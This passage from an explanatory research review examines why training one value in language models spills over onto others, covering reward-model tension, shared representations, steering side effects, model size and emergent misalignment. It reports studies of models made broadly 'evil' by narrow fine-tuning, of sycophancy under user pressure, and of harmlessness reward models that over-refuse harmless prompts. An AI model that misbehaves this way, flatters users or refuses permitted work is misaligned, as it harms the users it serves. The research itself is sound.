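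Reward models supplied the labels in this experiment, and the comparison covers only the objectives being trained. The experiment shows that disagreement between objectives can be useful information, but it doesn't show what happens to values that nobody labelled.

### Tension inside the reward model

A reward model can learn a poor compromise between values before anyone uses it to train a language model. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, a third only on helpfulness comparisons, a third only on harmlessness comparisons, and a third on both.

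The mixed models often did worse than the specialists. On two tests with requests that a model should decline, the harmlessness specialists preferred the right response 89% and 96% of the time. The mixed models got right only 33% and 43% of the cases that at least one specialist had judged correctly.

Tanwar and Atanasova then identified the 10% of neurons (individual units of the network) that were most active on each objective's data. Nearly half of these neurons were the same for both objectives. Switching off the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness specialists lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. When they copied the activity of the shared neurons from a specialist into a mixed model, the mixed model shifted in opposite directions depending on the kind of specialist.

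The overlap is about five times what chance would give, but some neurons are probably active on almost any text, and selecting by average activity would include them in both groups. The harmlessness specialists had also mostly learned to favour refusal. On the XSTest benchmark, they were right on 99% of the prompts that called for refusal but only 6% of the harmless prompts that looked dangerous. No mixed model could keep that habit and also learn to favour helpful answers when a question is harmless. Much of the tension may therefore come from what the harmlessness data taught.

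Gradient conflict in the language model can't have caused this tension, because no language model had yet been trained on the rewards. Gradients may still have conflicted within the reward model, since it learned both objectives by gradient descent, but Tanwar and Atanasova did not measure them. A separate reward model also can't explain spillover under DPO, which doesn't use one.

A useful test would be to sample many responses from an unchanged language model and keep the one with the highest reward. If harmlessness falls, the reward scores must be responsible, because the model's parameters haven't changed. If training on the same rewards causes a larger fall for the same gain in average reward, the training process is also contributing to the fall.

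### Values that share a representation

A language model may represent different values in similar ways, so that changing one changes another. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested for this with three kinds of good: moral, grammatical and economic. They took 17 descriptions of good and bad deeds and wrote versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correlation was 0.46. When rating grammar from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a sentence about funding clean water.

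Most of the open models showed this effect for grammar, but the closed ones did not. To test economic value, the researchers added cheap or expensive objects to the background of the same deeds. The Qwen model's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings but only 0.24 with actual prices. Grammar and price hardly affected the moral ratings, so the influence ran mostly one way.

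Cho and colleagues then found the direction in the model's activations that separates good deeds from bad ones. Reversing the activations along this direction made ratings of grammar and economic value more accurate, which suggests that the moral information had been interfering with them. Removing the direction did not reliably improve the ratings. The experiment involved no fine-tuning, so it shows that a shared representation exists but not that it causes spillover in training.

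Refusal may be a more important common factor, because a model that refuses less often can look more helpful, more creative and less safe at once. Sun, Conmy and Engels attributed much of the change in Olmo's values during DPO to less frequent refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) studied eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful, incomplete and impossible requests. Each kind had its own direction in the activations, and the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6.

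They then used activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations as it generates text and leaves its parameters unchanged. Steering along any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Part of this similarity may come from steering so strongly that refusal rates were close to their maximum. When the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that called for other kinds of refusal, so a single factor does not explain all refusals.

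Sycophancy also seems only partly tied to refusal. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) describes a method that adds a direction related to sycophancy during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. In the largest model, this cut learned sycophancy by 62.0% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Refusals of direct harmful requests rose by only 2.1%, while refusals under user pressure rose by 41.1%. Sycophancy may therefore be linked much more to giving in to pressure than to refusal in general.

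Similar representations and gradient interference predict different results when two values come up in different kinds of prompt. In the earlier single-layer formula, the dot product of two parameter gradients depends on the similarity of the activation gradients multiplied by the similarity of the inputs. A researcher could choose two values with similar activation gradients but very different inputs, and test each value on its own prompts. If only the representation of the values mattered, training one should change the other a good deal, whereas the parameter gradients would predict little change.

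### Spillover from steering

Steering also changes values that nobody meant to steer. In the three models tested in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), steering one behaviour changed another by a statistically significant amount in 33% to 50% of pairs. Typical changes were 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model toward more initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected only nine. Hundreds of the side effects followed a few common patterns. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for such effects, likewise found that suppressing refusal worsened social behaviours, such as sycophancy, most consistently.

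Overlap between the steering directions explains some of this. Suppose two directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, have length 1 and a cosine of 0.7. Adding $d_1$ to the activations also moves them by 0.7 along $d_2$. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, correct for this with the Gram matrix $G$, which lists the dot products between all the directions. If $D$ holds the directions as columns and $w$ lists the desired change along each, the corrected steering vector is:

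$$D\,G^{-1} w$$

In the example, this gives $1.96\,d_1 - 1.37\,d_2$, which moves the activations by 1 along $d_1$ and not at all along $d_2$. The correction resembles gradient projection, but it works on the activations and involves no training. It also makes the steering vector 40% longer.

Pan and colleagues steered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to climate policy questions toward four concerns, including social justice and duties to future generations. For each concern, a language model judged whether the steered or the original response emphasized it more, so picking the steered response 50% of the time means no change.

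| Steering | Target concern | Other concerns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

The correction made steering more selective, but mostly by reducing emphasis on the other concerns to below its original level. Uncorrected steering had left that emphasis almost unchanged on average. The correction therefore increased average spillover in this test when changes in either direction are counted. The judging method may contribute to this, because more text about one concern often leaves less room in an answer for the others.

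### Broad habits and narrow ones

A model fine-tuned on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, or about everything. Both habits would fit the training data, but the broad one may be easier to learn, which would explain emergent misalignment without any conflict between objectives. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that models reached the general solution more efficiently and that it was more stable.

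Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice using different learning rate schedules, looking for a narrower solution that fit the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. No run did so by a meaningful margin. This fits the idea that broad solutions are easier to find, but the search covered only one model and one dataset, and nothing in the loss rewarded good behaviour outside finance. They also found that fine-tuning on the most upvoted chemistry answers from an online forum caused some broad misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the most downvoted ones. Some of the misalignment may therefore come from losing earlier safety training.

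Misalignment spreads unevenly, however. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 test prompts were from the harmful training data in the original model's activations, for twelve combinations of model and dataset. The closer a prompt was to the centre of the training data, the more "evil" the model's answer tended to be after training. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before training. The −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts single answers, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the best layer.

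This pattern is roughly what the first-order rule predicts, since a training step should affect similar inputs more. It is also evidence against the idea that the model learns a single habit of misbehaving everywhere. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% even though the content stayed the same. In one model, the activation direction for misalignment learned from medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction learned from financial advice, but −0.04 with the direction learned from insecure code.

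Details of the data can also mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once, but that this apparent recovery was largely due to differences in response length.

Adding examples of good behaviour from other areas would let researchers directly compare broad and narrow solutions. If a model needs much more training or a larger parameter change to learn only the narrow habit equally well, ease of learning is a good explanation. If removing a few conflicting directions produces the narrow habit with almost no extra training or parameter change, gradient interference is a better explanation.

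### Model size

A small network may have to give up one skill to make room for another. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain how this happens in a simple network that can store only a limited number of features. The network keeps the features with the highest usefulness:

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is task $k$'s share of the data, and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the strength of feature $j$, or how much it matters for that task. Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and has features of strength 1, 0.5 and 0.2, while a rare task makes up 10% and has features of strength 1 and 0.5. The usefulness scores are 0.9, 0.45 and 0.18 for the common task and 0.1 and 0.05 for the rare one, so a network with room for three features learns nothing about the rare task.

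Huang and colleagues also trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, with occasional examples of an invented task. Smaller models tended to forget the task before the next examples arrived, while larger models retained more of it. To measure interference, the researchers compared the gradients from the ordinary text and the invented task in selected neurons. The average cosine between the two gradients was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09, and almost exactly 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02.

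A positive average cosine means ordinary text should have helped the task slightly. The smaller spread is therefore better evidence of reduced interference than the lower average. But cosines between unrelated gradients also shrink as models grow. The experiment used an artificial task in pretraining, and most models used in research on values are larger than the ones it tested.

Capacity seems less important for values. Liu and colleagues found similar spillovers in models of different sizes, whereas spillover should shrink as models grow if capacity were the main cause. Cho and colleagues also found almost no relationship between parameter count and the entanglement of moral value with grammar or price. Larger models might still help with rare values, so single-value training would be worth repeating on the same data across a much wider range of sizes.

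### Prompts that force a choice

Some prompts may have no response that satisfies both objectives. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked a model to respond repeatedly to prompts designed to test safety. More than 30% of its responses received the lowest helpfulness score. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 64 did not improve the distribution of scores.

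The MORA paper concludes that the prompts themselves limit how well a response can do on both objectives. MORA rewrites such prompts to include a second purpose, then trains the model on pairs of responses to the new prompts. When the model was trained on both objectives at once, MORA improved the average reward by 4.6%.

The evidence for a hard limit is weaker than this suggests. Sampling more responses from the same model shows only what that model tends to write. A person might be able to decline a dangerous request, explain the risk and suggest something useful, even if the model never does. Rewriting a prompt also changes the question, so better results on the new prompt don't show what was possible on the old one.

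Their baselines show that both objectives could improve together. The starting model gave harmless responses 46.7% of the time, and its helpfulness win rate was 50% by definition. Ordinary DPO on both objectives at once, with pairs chosen from 16 attempts per prompt, raised these to 99.5% and 54.4%. When the researchers trained the objectives one after the other, harmlessness was just as high, but the helpfulness win rate fell to 39.6%. Since training the objectives separately rather than together made such a difference, the prompts can't be the whole explanation.

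Skilled writers could test for a real limit by trying to write a response to each prompt that does well on both objectives. If they can't, changing the gradients won't help. If they can, but a model trained on their responses still sacrifices one objective for the other, the cause is the training or the model. It is usually possible to correct someone kindly, so such a limit probably explains little of the spillover between warmth and honesty.

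### Values that move together without training

The strongest argument that gradients are not the only cause comes from prompting. A prompt changes no parameters, so the first-order rule does not apply, yet values still shift together. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing models to be warm could lower their accuracy, as fine-tuning them for warmth did. Chen and Shen report about as much coupling between values under prompting as under training, although much of it may be noise.

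Context can have this effect even without an instruction to show a value. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so adding text was not enough to cause the increase.

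Some evidence also suggests that training adds little to the range of values a prompt brings out. Arora and colleagues counted how many different values each model expressed. For already fine-tuned models, prompting combined with training gave about the same number as prompting alone, though the values themselves may have differed.

Prompting and training also have different effects. Choi and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on value profiles made it much more toxic, while describing the same profiles in a prompt barely increased its toxicity. Li, Dai and colleagues found that models' answers were strongly related to distance from the harmful training data after training, but showed no such relationship when the models were prompted to adopt an evil persona. Prompting and training may therefore act through some of the same links between values but spread their effects differently. A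 direct comparison would measure how every value changes under both methods in the same model, then check whether the same pairs of values move together.

A defender of the gradient explanation can reply that data and representations affect training through gradients. The training data determine which tokens contribute to a layer's gradient. The model's representations determine the layer's inputs and, together with the loss, its activation gradients. If warm responses contain flattery, and the model represents flattery and warmth similarly, both facts will affect the gradient. The explanations would then describe the same process at different levels.

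Zhang and colleagues have some evidence for the link between representations and training. The more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed the two. This held for activations at the last token of the prompt. We would expect this if existing representations determine where a training step acts.

The reply makes the gradient explanation harder to refute, but also less informative. One could trace the effects of prompting to gradients too, because pretraining built the representations that prompts act on. But that would give no reason to expect PCGrad to break the link between the values during later fine-tuning. Gradient interference explains more than the data and representations do only if changing the update alone changes the spillover.

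To test this with prompts as well, a researcher could train two copies of a model on the same data to the same level of warmth, using projection to protect honesty in only one of them, and then instruct both to be warm. If the projected copy is more honest after training but still becomes less honest when instructed to be warm, projection has changed what the model learned without removing the underlying link between the two values. If both copies lose the same amount of honesty during training, the conflict that projection removed probably didn't cause the loss.
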